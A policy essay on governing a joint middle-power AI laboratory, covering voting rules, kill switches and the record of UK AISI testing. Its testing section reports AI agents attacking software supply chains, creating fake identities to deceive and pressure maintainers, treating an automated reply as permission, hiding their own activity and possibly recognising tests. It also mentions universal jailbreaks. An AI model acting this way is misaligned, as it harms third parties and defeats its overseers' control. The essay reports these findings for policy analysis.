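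Secrecy makes errors of judgement more likely and harder to discover. Belfield blames it in part for several Cold War panics, including American fears of a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap", because few people could see the evidence and challenge it. He recommends a culture of internal debate, strong protection for whistleblowers, and oversight by Congress and the courts. If several countries owned a laboratory, they would also have to agree on whose legislature and courts would oversee it. A French engineer who took her worries to the Canadian parliament might be protected as a whistleblower in one country and treated as a criminal in the other.

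*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) takes Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens, as a precedent for operating protocols and decision-making. This approach is attractive because members could agree on what would trigger a halt before anyone had a result to defend. The comparison is imperfect because AI developers may be surprised by what their model can do, whereas virologists generally know which virus they are handling.

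### How the members would vote

CERN has the simplest voting rule, giving each member state one vote in the Council however much it pays. The treaty text (FCDO, 1960) has two main exceptions. A state generally can't vote on a supplementary programme that it doesn't help to fund, and it loses its vote altogether if it owes more than two years' contributions, unless two-thirds of all members let it keep voting. Appointments require only a simple majority of the states voting, though CERN prefers consensus (CERN, 2007). The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* requires two-thirds of all member states to approve a change to the definition of a programme.

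The clause on ending CERN's original programme, as reproduced by the Slovenian legal publisher Tax-Fin-Lex, allows the Council to drop the programme by a two-thirds majority, but only if no state taking part in it votes against. A single participant could therefore keep the programme going. This protects physicists who have spent years preparing an experiment, but in an AI laboratory the same rule would let any one member keep a dangerous training run going. The laboratory's founders would need to reverse the default by requiring members to renew their approval at set points, so that a deadlock would stop the run.

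Intelsat gave more votes to the countries that used the system more. The founders estimated use from international telephone traffic and domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, which helped the United States because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes. New members could never hold more than 17 per cent between them, and the founders gave up votes to them in proportion to their own shares. Forethought puts the guaranteed American minimum at 50.5 per cent, but reducing 60.1 by 17 per cent gives 49.9, so one of the figures must be slightly wrong.

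The United States could block any decision, but for fourteen kinds of important decision it needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes to get its way, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. If the members hadn't agreed after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans alone could delay a launch but not prevent it. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

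This compromise was clever for a commercial satellite system but would be risky for frontier AI, because a majority that wanted to go ahead could wait until the objectors lost their veto. Smaller members did gain more influence later. New agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40 per cent and created an assembly in which each country had one vote, though votes on the board that ran the system still depended on shares. Forethought explains that the United States was willing to give up later influence because it cared most about the early decisions, such as which type of satellite to build. Allies should be wary of a similar bargain on AI for the same reason, since equality after nine years won't help them much if the most dangerous decisions come in the first few.

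Belfield considers making decisions by consensus, by one vote per state, or by votes weighted partly by contributions. He thinks each would risk either gridlock or the United States being outvoted, so he expects the US government to make the decisions and only notify or consult its allies. The allies could complain and, ultimately, leave. His closest precedent is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with several allies. Their access depended partly on how much they paid.

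A worried minority has little leverage in a coalition that is hard to leave, because a threat to leave only matters if the member could carry it out. Belfield doubts that Japan or South Korea could easily defy Washington while relying on it for defence against China. Leicht would hold members together by making those who leave forfeit their stake, but this would also penalise a member that left because it thought the laboratory had become reckless.

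Neither of the two main plans for a middle-power laboratory fills this gap. Leicht would reserve full voting rights for the core members, but he doesn't explain how they would vote or whether they could vote on a training run, and he gives his czars no stated power to stop one. Abecassis and colleagues devote one short paragraph to governance. They want member states to oversee the laboratory while its appointed leaders have operational freedom, and they want quick decisions, without the long search for consensus that has slowed other international projects. They don't specify who could halt training, what evidence would justify it or how many votes it would take. Leaving those details to the founding governments is reasonable in a short memo, but the claim that joint ownership improves oversight depends almost entirely on those details.

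The philosopher William MacAskill sets out the most explicit plan in *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that followed the rules, and the rest would be for sale. Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

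The second condition, the need for five other founders, may be the only check on the United States. Companies could buy shares but would get no votes. If unsold shares carried no votes either, the United States would start with 52 of at most 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and could reach two-thirds by itself. Yet MacAskill leaves the condition out of the draft treaty at the end of his note. His list of major decisions covers deploying a model and releasing its weights but not starting a training run, so as drafted, US allies could delay a model's deployment but couldn't vote down its training.

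### Making the machines stop

A vote has no effect if the people who run the data centre ignore it. The state that hosts the computers could refuse to shut them down even if its partners voted to do so. Where the chips are located therefore matters at least as much as how the votes are divided.

Belfield describes two technical ways to spread this control. In the first, chips would begin a large training run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature, giving each a veto at the start. In the second, a small extra processor on each chip would slow or stop the chip unless it regularly received a fresh certificate from an outside party. A member could use this to interrupt a run already under way. He discusses both mainly as ways to make smuggled chips useless, and both would need further development before a laboratory could rely on them.

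MacAskill proposes putting half the computing power outside the United States and fitting every data centre with a kill switch that the leaders of all the founding states could use. He admits that Washington might refuse. A milder version would give each founding state its own share of the chips, which it could destroy if it thought the others had broken the agreement. The threat would deter a partner from seizing the project, but few governments would destroy hardware worth billions of dollars over an ambiguous test result.

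Stopping a training run also leaves a partly trained model, and anyone with a copy could finish training it elsewhere. MacAskill would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree before anyone could unlock them. This would protect a stored model fairly well, but it would do less for one in daily use, because the chips need the unlocked weights whenever the model trains or answers a question.

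### A worked example with five members

Suppose five members vote on whether a training run should go ahead. Each has a 0.2 probability of misjudging it, whether that means taking a dangerous run for a safe one or the reverse, and their errors are independent. A single owner would be wrong one time in five. A majority is wrong only when at least three members are wrong at once:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

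If five members each err independently 20 per cent of the time, a majority of them errs 5.8 per cent of the time. If all five must approve, they let through only 0.03 per cent of dangerous runs (0.2⁵), because all five would have to be wrong. But they also block 67 per cent of safe runs (1 − 0.8⁵), because one mistaken member is enough. The laboratory could resubmit a blocked run, but if members judged it afresh each time, a safe run would need about three attempts on average, and a laboratory trying to keep up with American companies might not survive the delay.

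The weak assumption is that the five members err independently, since they would probably all read the same test report, which the laboratory itself might have written. Suppose the report misleads all five in one case out of ten. Each member's overall error rate stays at 0.2 if each also errs independently in a ninth of the remaining cases.

| Votes needed to approve | Dangerous run approved, independent errors | Safe run blocked, independent errors | Dangerous run approved, shared report | Safe run blocked, shared report |
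|---|---|---|---|---|
| One owner decides | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Three of five | 5.8% | 5.8% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 26% | 10.1% | 19% |
| All five | 0.03% | 67% | 10.0% | 50% |

With a shared report, all the members make the same mistake in 10 per cent of cases, so no voting rule can bring the risk of approving a dangerous run below that level. Moving from a majority to unanimity reduces the risk by only one percentage point but raises the chance of blocking a safe run from 11 to 50 per cent. A second source of evidence would help far more. If one of the five ran its own tests, with the same 0.2 error rate but no connection to the shared report, unanimity would approve a dangerous run only 2 per cent of the time. Members who care about safety should therefore probably put less effort into bargaining over vote shares and more into funding a separate testing team.

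A rule like Intelsat's falls somewhere in between. Suppose one member has 60 per cent of the votes, the other four have 10 per cent each, and all five members' errors are again independent. If approval requires the large member plus another 12.5 per cent of the votes, at least two small members must agree, and a dangerous run is approved 3.6 per cent of the time. If the additional share required falls to 8.5 per cent, one small member is enough, and the risk more than triples to 11.8 per cent, even though the members know nothing more about the run.

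Shared interests weaken joint voting even more than shared evidence does. If three of the five members host the data centres and vote for every run because their regions need the jobs, a majority will approve every dangerous run. Under a unanimity rule, a dangerous run would pass only if the other two members were both wrong, which would happen 4 per cent of the time. If four members always vote yes, only the fifth might object, and the risk is back to 20 per cent.

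It is hard to say how often this would happen. The German Marshall Fund's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* describes these countries' interests as often divergent and sometimes in conflict, which makes deadlock more likely and a joint error less likely. But they may agree too easily to go ahead, because by the time of the vote all of them would have spent a great deal of money and would want a model to show for it.

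The 0.2 error rate is invented, and a real government's error rate would depend on its experts and the run. The example still shows that adding owners reduces error only if they bring their own evidence and are free to say no.

### Who would control a decisive system

A better argument for shared ownership may be that it would make the model harder to use to seize power. A leader who attempts a coup today needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems could do much of these people's work, a small group that controlled the systems could seize power with far fewer accomplices. The danger is greatest if one system is far more capable than the others and one government, or one faction inside it, can decide who controls that system.

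Under joint ownership, more people could refuse to take part in misusing advanced AI. Belfield argues that a national leader could secretly decide to use it in a surprise attack, but would find it hard to secretly persuade several allies and companies to join in. Rival states might therefore feel less threatened by a joint project and have less reason to sabotage it. MacAskill adds that each member would demand checks on the others for fear of losing power to them. He also thinks few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the median leader in a democratic coalition is much less likely to want to be one than a leader picked at random.

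This is a good argument for a coalition in which the median member decides, but a much weaker one for MacAskill's proposal, in which the United States could win most votes alone. Under that proposal, protection would come mainly from the kill switches and the divided weights, the parts the United States would have most reason to reject.

Sharing one project among several owners is a different safeguard from having several projects, and the two can conflict. In the later stages of Belfield's plan, chipmakers would sell their best chips first, and perhaps only, to the partnership, and the number of Western frontier projects might fall from about four to one. A single project with a clear lead would have less reason to skip tests to beat a competitor, and it could afford stronger security than a private company. MacAskill goes further and thinks most of the benefit would come from a project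 that has at least a temporary monopoly on AGI and prevents the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. A project with a monopoly could slow down or pause at a dangerous moment without being overtaken.

But merging the projects would remove the outside check. If a faction captures one of four companies, the other three still have comparable systems, and the government can turn to them for help. If it captures the only project, the only safeguards left are the internal voting rules and the physical controls. Belfield acknowledges that merging would concentrate power and eliminate competing technical approaches, but he notes that rising costs may concentrate the industry anyway. MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project since first drafting his note. He now thinks it more likely that AI research will accelerate less dramatically than he had feared, and that ordinary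 commercial incentives will lead companies to make their systems do what people intend.

Belfield and MacAskill both assume that the United States takes part. A laboratory that belonged only to middle powers would put no American project under shared control, so it couldn't stop a faction in Washington from misusing an American model. It could offer a second AI project outside the faction's control, but that would help only if the laboratory was close to the frontier. The benefit would also come from having more projects, which is the opposite of what Belfield and MacAskill recommend, so supporters of a middle-power laboratory can't simply borrow their argument.

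### Whose consent

Legitimacy is separate from safety. If three governments secretly built a safe model that put millions of people elsewhere out of work, those people could fairly complain that nobody had asked them. A training run openly approved by twenty parliaments would have a much better claim to acceptance, even if it were reckless.

Belfield calls a project legitimate if people widely accept its process as fair or right and if it spreads the benefits broadly. He adds that the changes AI brings may be so profound that they require democratic consent. In his judgement, an allied project is more legitimate than a national one, and a national one is more legitimate than a private company. But a project can meet one part of his definition without the other. For example, a company that gave everybody free medical advice would spread the benefits without giving anyone a vote.

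Abecassis and colleagues expect that distributing decision-making power would strengthen the members' legitimacy at home and abroad. The laboratory's security rules could weaken that legitimacy at home by keeping parliaments from learning how their governments voted. The choice of voting rule also determines who gets represented. With one vote per state, Luxembourg, which has under 700,000 people, would count for as much in a laboratory like EFAI as Germany, which has more than 80 million. If votes were weighted by money, the richest governments would have most of the power. According to KEI (2024), a non-profit group, most treaties give each state one vote, but the main exception lets a body such as the EU vote on behalf of its members. If the EU voted for Portugal, there would be two layers of government, Lisbon and Brussels, between Portuguese voters and the laboratory.

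The claim about legitimacy abroad is harder to defend. Nearly all the likely members are rich, and they can't consent to a treaty on behalf of Kenya or Bangladesh. Intelsat's founders had the same problem, partly by choice. The US government kept developing countries out of the first negotiations because it expected them to demand one vote per nation. It also feared that the Soviet Union would delay any talks held through the United Nations. Developing countries later joined in large numbers, and after nine years the assembly gave them equal votes, but by then the founders had chosen and built the system.

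Most proposals offer outsiders benefits instead of power. MacAskill would give 10 per cent of the equity to countries in good standing, with half split equally among them and half divided by population. To qualify, a country outside the project would have to refrain from training frontier models without permission. He concedes that his choice of founders is unjust to most of the world's people, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any international control. Belfield notes the moral argument that everyone should share the gains from AI because everyone shares the risks, but he observes that many international agreements are closer to bargains, in which poorer countries get benefits because they have something to trade.

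The Jakarta Post's *The promise of a middle power alliance* (2026), an opinion article about trade and aid, argues that the legitimacy of any middle-power coalition depends on its support for the world's most vulnerable economies. It calls on the EU to lead efforts to close a $60 billion gap left by American aid cuts. By that standard, a laboratory might earn poor countries' goodwill by offering them cheap access to a good model, but those countries would still have no vote on whether it trained the next one.

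Opinion surveys could show whether people accept shared control of an AI project. A useful survey would describe a specific project and its voting rule, and ask people in Kenya as well as Germany whether they would accept a training run that their own government had opposed. Asking people whom they trust to regulate AI wouldn't show whether they accept shared control, since some may trust the EU as a regulator because it doesn't own a laboratory.

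## What middle powers have achieved as testers and regulators

Middle powers already oversee frontier models to some extent without building any. British officials test American models before release, the EU can fine the companies that sell them, and 24 governments signed at least one of two declarations on frontier AI in the autumn of 2026. A joint laboratory would be justified as a safety measure only if it improved on this oversight. So far middle powers have been much better at inspecting models than at getting anyone to change them, and there is no public record of one stopping a frontier training run.

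### Testing what models can do

UK AISI measures models' hacking ability in two ways. It sets them 95 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and puts them in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack without help. On the expert-level short tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

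One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step break-in at a small company. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April 2026, and GPT-5.5 later finished it in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI acknowledged that the range was an easy target in some respects, because nobody was defending it and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. But the test may also have understated what Mythos Preview could do, because the model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

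The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range as a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research, with a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automatic protection on its machines. The designers planted no route for an attacker to find. The model starts with a network connection but no login, and has to recover the hash (a scrambled form) of the administrator's password for the research systems.

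AISI published the results on 1 December:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Twelve wins in a row practically rule out luck, but the sample is too small to prove near-certain success. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would still have about a 5 per cent chance of winning all twelve.

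The conditions favoured the models, though. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking in from outside. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this as a position of "assumed compromise". The test therefore measured what a model can do once it is inside a network, but not how hard it is to get in.

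Twelve runs at the median price cost about $2,000. The institute also has to pay the people who design the range and read the transcripts, but the total is still a tiny fraction of the billions a joint laboratory would spend on one training run.

### Testing what models do unasked

In September, AISI reported on whether models attack targets that nobody asked them to attack. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with no connection to live systems, and switched off the model's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed an attack on the software supply chain, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people use. The rate was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*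 (2026). Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

The testers then tightened the instructions, restricting Astra to a list of local systems. It still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI considers the test's main weakness to be that Astra may have recognised the simulation and changed its behaviour as a result.

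OpenAI's own tests gave more favourable results. The system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the model, describes Astra as better aligned than Sol, partly because of a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra received 34 of the more serious flags for misbehaviour and Sol received 73, or roughly 0.06 and 0.13 per cent of tasks.

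Both results can be correct. OpenAI sampled ordinary work, in which serious misbehaviour is rare, while AISI drew on earlier incidents to build situations more likely to provoke it. A developer that looked only at the overall count from ordinary work could easily miss the increase that AISI found. This is a good reason to have testers outside the company, which the British government could provide without owning a share in OpenAI.

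### Whether the tests changed anything

The September finding did not stop OpenAI from releasing Astra. The company began the release on 3 September, and AISI published its post on the 28th. OpenAI could reasonably argue that its standard safeguards, which AISI had switched off, exist to block such attacks.

The December result also came out after the release, when GPT-6.2 Astra had been on the market for two weeks, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. OpenAI said that AISI had tested an earlier version and that the model on sale had stricter safeguards, with additional security checks for customers who wanted wider access. The British tests may have contributed to those measures, but TRT Haber does not report OpenAI saying so.

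The effect on defenders is easier to trace. The prime minister received the findings before he gave a statement on keeping AI under human control. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It also advised them to deal with vulnerabilities within hours and to take old systems offline if they can't monitor or patch them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The centre admitted that none of this advice was new, but the test gave organisations a reason to act on it sooner.

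The best evidence that testing has changed the models' own safeguards comes from September 2025, when AISI described its voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security and both companies published their own accounts. Anthropic wrote that government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safeguards, and that it had restructured its defences as a result. OpenAI wrote that the British team had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to fixes. The companies had an interest in making the partnership look productive, but they had little reason to invent accounts of outsiders defeating their defences.

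In DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, Britain's AI minister describes working with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before wide use. According to the release, the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Safeguards had clearly improved, but AISI could still bypass them in every system it tested. It is unclear how much of the improvement was due to AISI, since developers also test and repair their own safeguards.

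All these changes happened only because a developer agreed to them. AISI can persuade a company by showing it a working attack, but has no legal power to make the company respond.

### When tests reached real people

In late July 2026, AISI was comparing an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. The testers had given the models access to the open internet, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records that in 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

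In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people files containing malicious code. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate with agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left.

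Nobody had told the agents either to deceive anyone or not to. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led them to believe that they couldn't solve the task without exceeding its scope. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents behaved the same way in some runs with the correct instructions.

AISI noticed the problem on 28 July, three days after it began, when general security monitoring detected traffic leaving through Tor, a network that hides its source. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. A human maintainer had refused the malicious code, and the investigation found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI admits that only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome in several cases.

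Private testing produced similar accidents. Earlier in the year, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems because a misconfiguration left a contractor's test environment connected to the internet. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that when AISI disclosed its incident on 4 August, another tester also disclosed attempts to hack third-party systems, some of them successful. Developers' own tests caused some of the worst breaches, including the one at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files.

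AISI notified GitHub, where most of the activity took place, and helped it remove what the agents had left behind. It asked the evaluation organisation METR for an independent review, and began adding live monitoring and tighter network controls. Testers must now justify internet access for each evaluation. By December the institute was running the Zero Energy range with the internet off. This precaution mattered because the range turned out to have a misconfigured router. A new government testing body will need this kind of containment from the first day, because its staff will be handling strong models with the safeguards removed.

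### Access on Washington's terms

AISI can test only the models that developers give it. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 at the start of September, the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

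Later that month the US government intervened more directly. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes a senior official's explanation that "they're American companies". The official also said that Washington wanted to secure its own systems first. That priority is understandable when models can break into networks, but it gives allies less time to prepare for the same models.

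By 11 October the White House had reversed its decision, according to a Telegraph report cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). AISI later had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, which fits the report, though the reasons for the reversal aren't public. The British and American institutes had agreed in 2024 to share access to models, but this formal agreement hadn't protected the British institute from a change of policy in Washington.

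Middle powers have also made agreements with one another. AISI has partnerships with Australia and Germany, and Britain and Canada renewed their partnership in October. The institutes compare their methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which met in Seoul in July 2026. The St Kitts Nevis Observer describes plans to set common security standards, exchange staff, coordinate evaluations and send sensitive reports through intelligence channels. These arrangements should reduce duplicated work and help smaller institutes learn from AISI's mistakes, but they cannot give middle powers access to an American model that the US government wants to keep in the country.

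### Binding rules and voluntary ones

The EU has much stronger formal powers than AISI. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

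The Commission thus has a legal right to evaluate models that British testers can only ask to evaluate. But its powers mainly concern models that companies offer in the EU, and many of the most alarming incidents of 2026 happened in tests, before a release or with safeguards that customers can't switch off. AISI likewise concluded from its July incident that harm can also come from agents that developers and testers run internally.

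Elsewhere the rules are weaker. Schwab and colleagues looked for four kinds of provision in twenty jurisdictions: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen had at least three kinds, but only 22 per cent of all the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to have their models evaluated. The prohibitions covered uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so regulators usually cannot act until somebody misuses a system.

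The study is a working paper, and because it counts provisions, it gives a trivial law the same weight as a strong one. Still, it found that none of the rules it covers requires anyone to report near misses. The attempted attack on the open-source project was a near miss, and the public knows about it because AISI chose to publish. Britain is now considering a law requiring serious AI incidents to be reported, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Such a law would be more useful if it also covered attempts that a careful volunteer happened to stop.

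### The declarations of autumn 2026

Norway and Finland led the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, published on 21 September 2026 during the UN General Assembly. The text calls on companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment, with enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. It also calls on governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents, and on UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

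*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) has 22 signatures from the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Some press reports give 21 countries, perhaps because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. The group is varied, but it lacks the two countries that host the leading developers, and it lacks Britain, the middle power with the most experience of testing them.

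The Paris declaration of 9 November brought in some of the missing governments and, more importantly, some of the companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The American and Chinese governments did not join, and neither did Google or Meta, according to BetaKit.

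Signatory developers promised to install shutdown mechanisms for models under their control, including during training and internal use. This is the most valuable commitment in the text because it covers the stage when the summer's accidents happened. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and governments promised whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns.

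The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with existing practices and arrangements. A company could decline to share a model with AISI and still argue that it had kept the promise. The declaration sets no penalties, and the signatories agreed only to explore whether they need a new mechanism for cooperating on incidents.

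### How much leverage middle powers have

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, argues that efforts like these are misdirected because middle powers can't exert much influence over how American and Chinese companies develop AI. A developer that found an EU rule too burdensome would ask the US government for help, he says, and Europe would probably back down. He also says no American administration would let the UN decide what happens in American laboratories. He thinks the EU's privacy law succeeded because officials negotiated it before many voters or foreign leaders were paying attention, and that AI now gets far too much attention for that to work again.

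He also considers the attempt harmful because it lets opponents in the United States portray AI safety as a European import and weakens advocates' influence with their own governments, which would rather use their limited leverage for national interests. He wants middle powers to concentrate on deployment by defending themselves against misuse, protecting workers' incomes, and avoiding conflicts that sudden changes in power might cause. Governments that can't regulate a model at its source have a strong reason to pay for defences.

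Leicht wrote this before the two declarations. The United States did not sign, which fits his argument. OpenAI's and Anthropic's signatures fit it less well, although a company gives up little by signing a text with so many qualifications.

Supporters of regulation reply that companies need access to large markets. Leicht partly agrees, saying that if a company can't build a separate product for a vital market, the conditions for entering that market will in effect regulate development. Writers reviewed by Schwab and colleagues disagree about whether AI companies can keep their markets separate. One view is that companies can sell the same model everywhere with fuller paperwork for Europeans, so European rules needn't change anything elsewhere. The opposing view is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that signatories will find it cheaper to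 apply them worldwide.

A rule's effect outside its own market depends largely on what it requires. A company can write a risk report for one market, but if it has to protect a model's weights from theft, it has to protect every copy. Companies can also separate customers by country when they have time to prepare. The June 2026 cut-off affected everyone, but in September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only. A demanding European rule might therefore lead a developer to delay or withhold a model in Europe instead of making it safer.

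Market access has worked as leverage at least once, on a smaller scale. In 2023, after Italy's data-protection authority intervened, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks and added privacy controls and age checks before restoring it. However, those changes were easy to make, and the US government did not yet treat ChatGPT as a matter of national strategy.

Middle powers could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment. Leicht agrees that this is real leverage but calls using it economically suicidal. Such a threat is believable only when a country is already desperate, so it might deter Washington from something extreme, but it wouldn't get AISI an early copy of the next model.

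Verification is a more promising source of influence because the great powers need it. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which suggests that American officials value British expertise. Schwab and colleagues think that middle powers acting individually can't write treaties that bind the leading laboratories, but could build the systems such treaties would need. If the United States and China ever agreed to limit AI, each would want someone to check the other. A tester with a good record and no frontier developer of its own might be more acceptable to both, though China would have reason to doubt the neutrality of a close American ally.

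Testing also makes the choice between development and deployment less stark than Leicht suggests. AISI studied how dangerous a new American model was, and British companies had advice the same day on defending themselves against it. A government that stopped examining frontier models would know less about what it had to defend against.

### A coalition to prevent superintelligence

Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour, Andrea Miotti and Eva Behrens propose that middle powers go much further and unite to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence, rather than try to build it themselves. By superintelligence they mean AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. A country that thinks such AI could kill its citizens has the same interest in stopping it whether the developer is in California or Beijing, and funding a third attempt would not make that country safer.

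Leicht discusses a paper from the safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI that is almost certainly this one. On his account, the middle powers would threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure to force a former ally to accept limits. He praises the paper for being honest about what it would take to affect American development from outside, but thinks the plan is politically impossible. Members would have to commit everything with no way to back out, while any one of them could gain a great deal from a separate deal with Washington. American voters would also be offended that foreign governments were trying to restrict their economy without their consent.

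The objection about separate deals is hard to answer, because middle powers have so far struggled to agree even on statements that required almost nothing of them. Germany signed the Call for Control but not the Paris declaration, and Britain, France and Japan did the reverse. Governments that have agreed only to explore an international institution are far from risking a confrontation with the United States.

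The coalition would also have to know whether a developer was approaching superintelligence, possibly in secret. AISI's experience in September shows how easily outsiders can lose sight of a new model. A joint laboratory might help by giving people first-hand experience of frontier development. But it would make the coalition's demand harder to defend, because members would be asking the United States and China to stop short of superintelligence while themselves funding a laboratory meant to catch up with both countries.

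## Whether another developer makes the race more dangerous

A joint laboratory would add a competitor to a race that several leading participants already call too fast. Critics expect each new competitor to give the others another reason to cut corners on safety. Mathematical models of technology races only partly support this view. In the best-known model, an extra competitor is dangerous if it is close behind the leader and strongly opposed to the leader winning, but otherwise it may make no difference.

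### How a race wears down safety

That model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

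A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity, or how much it minds the rival's victory. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

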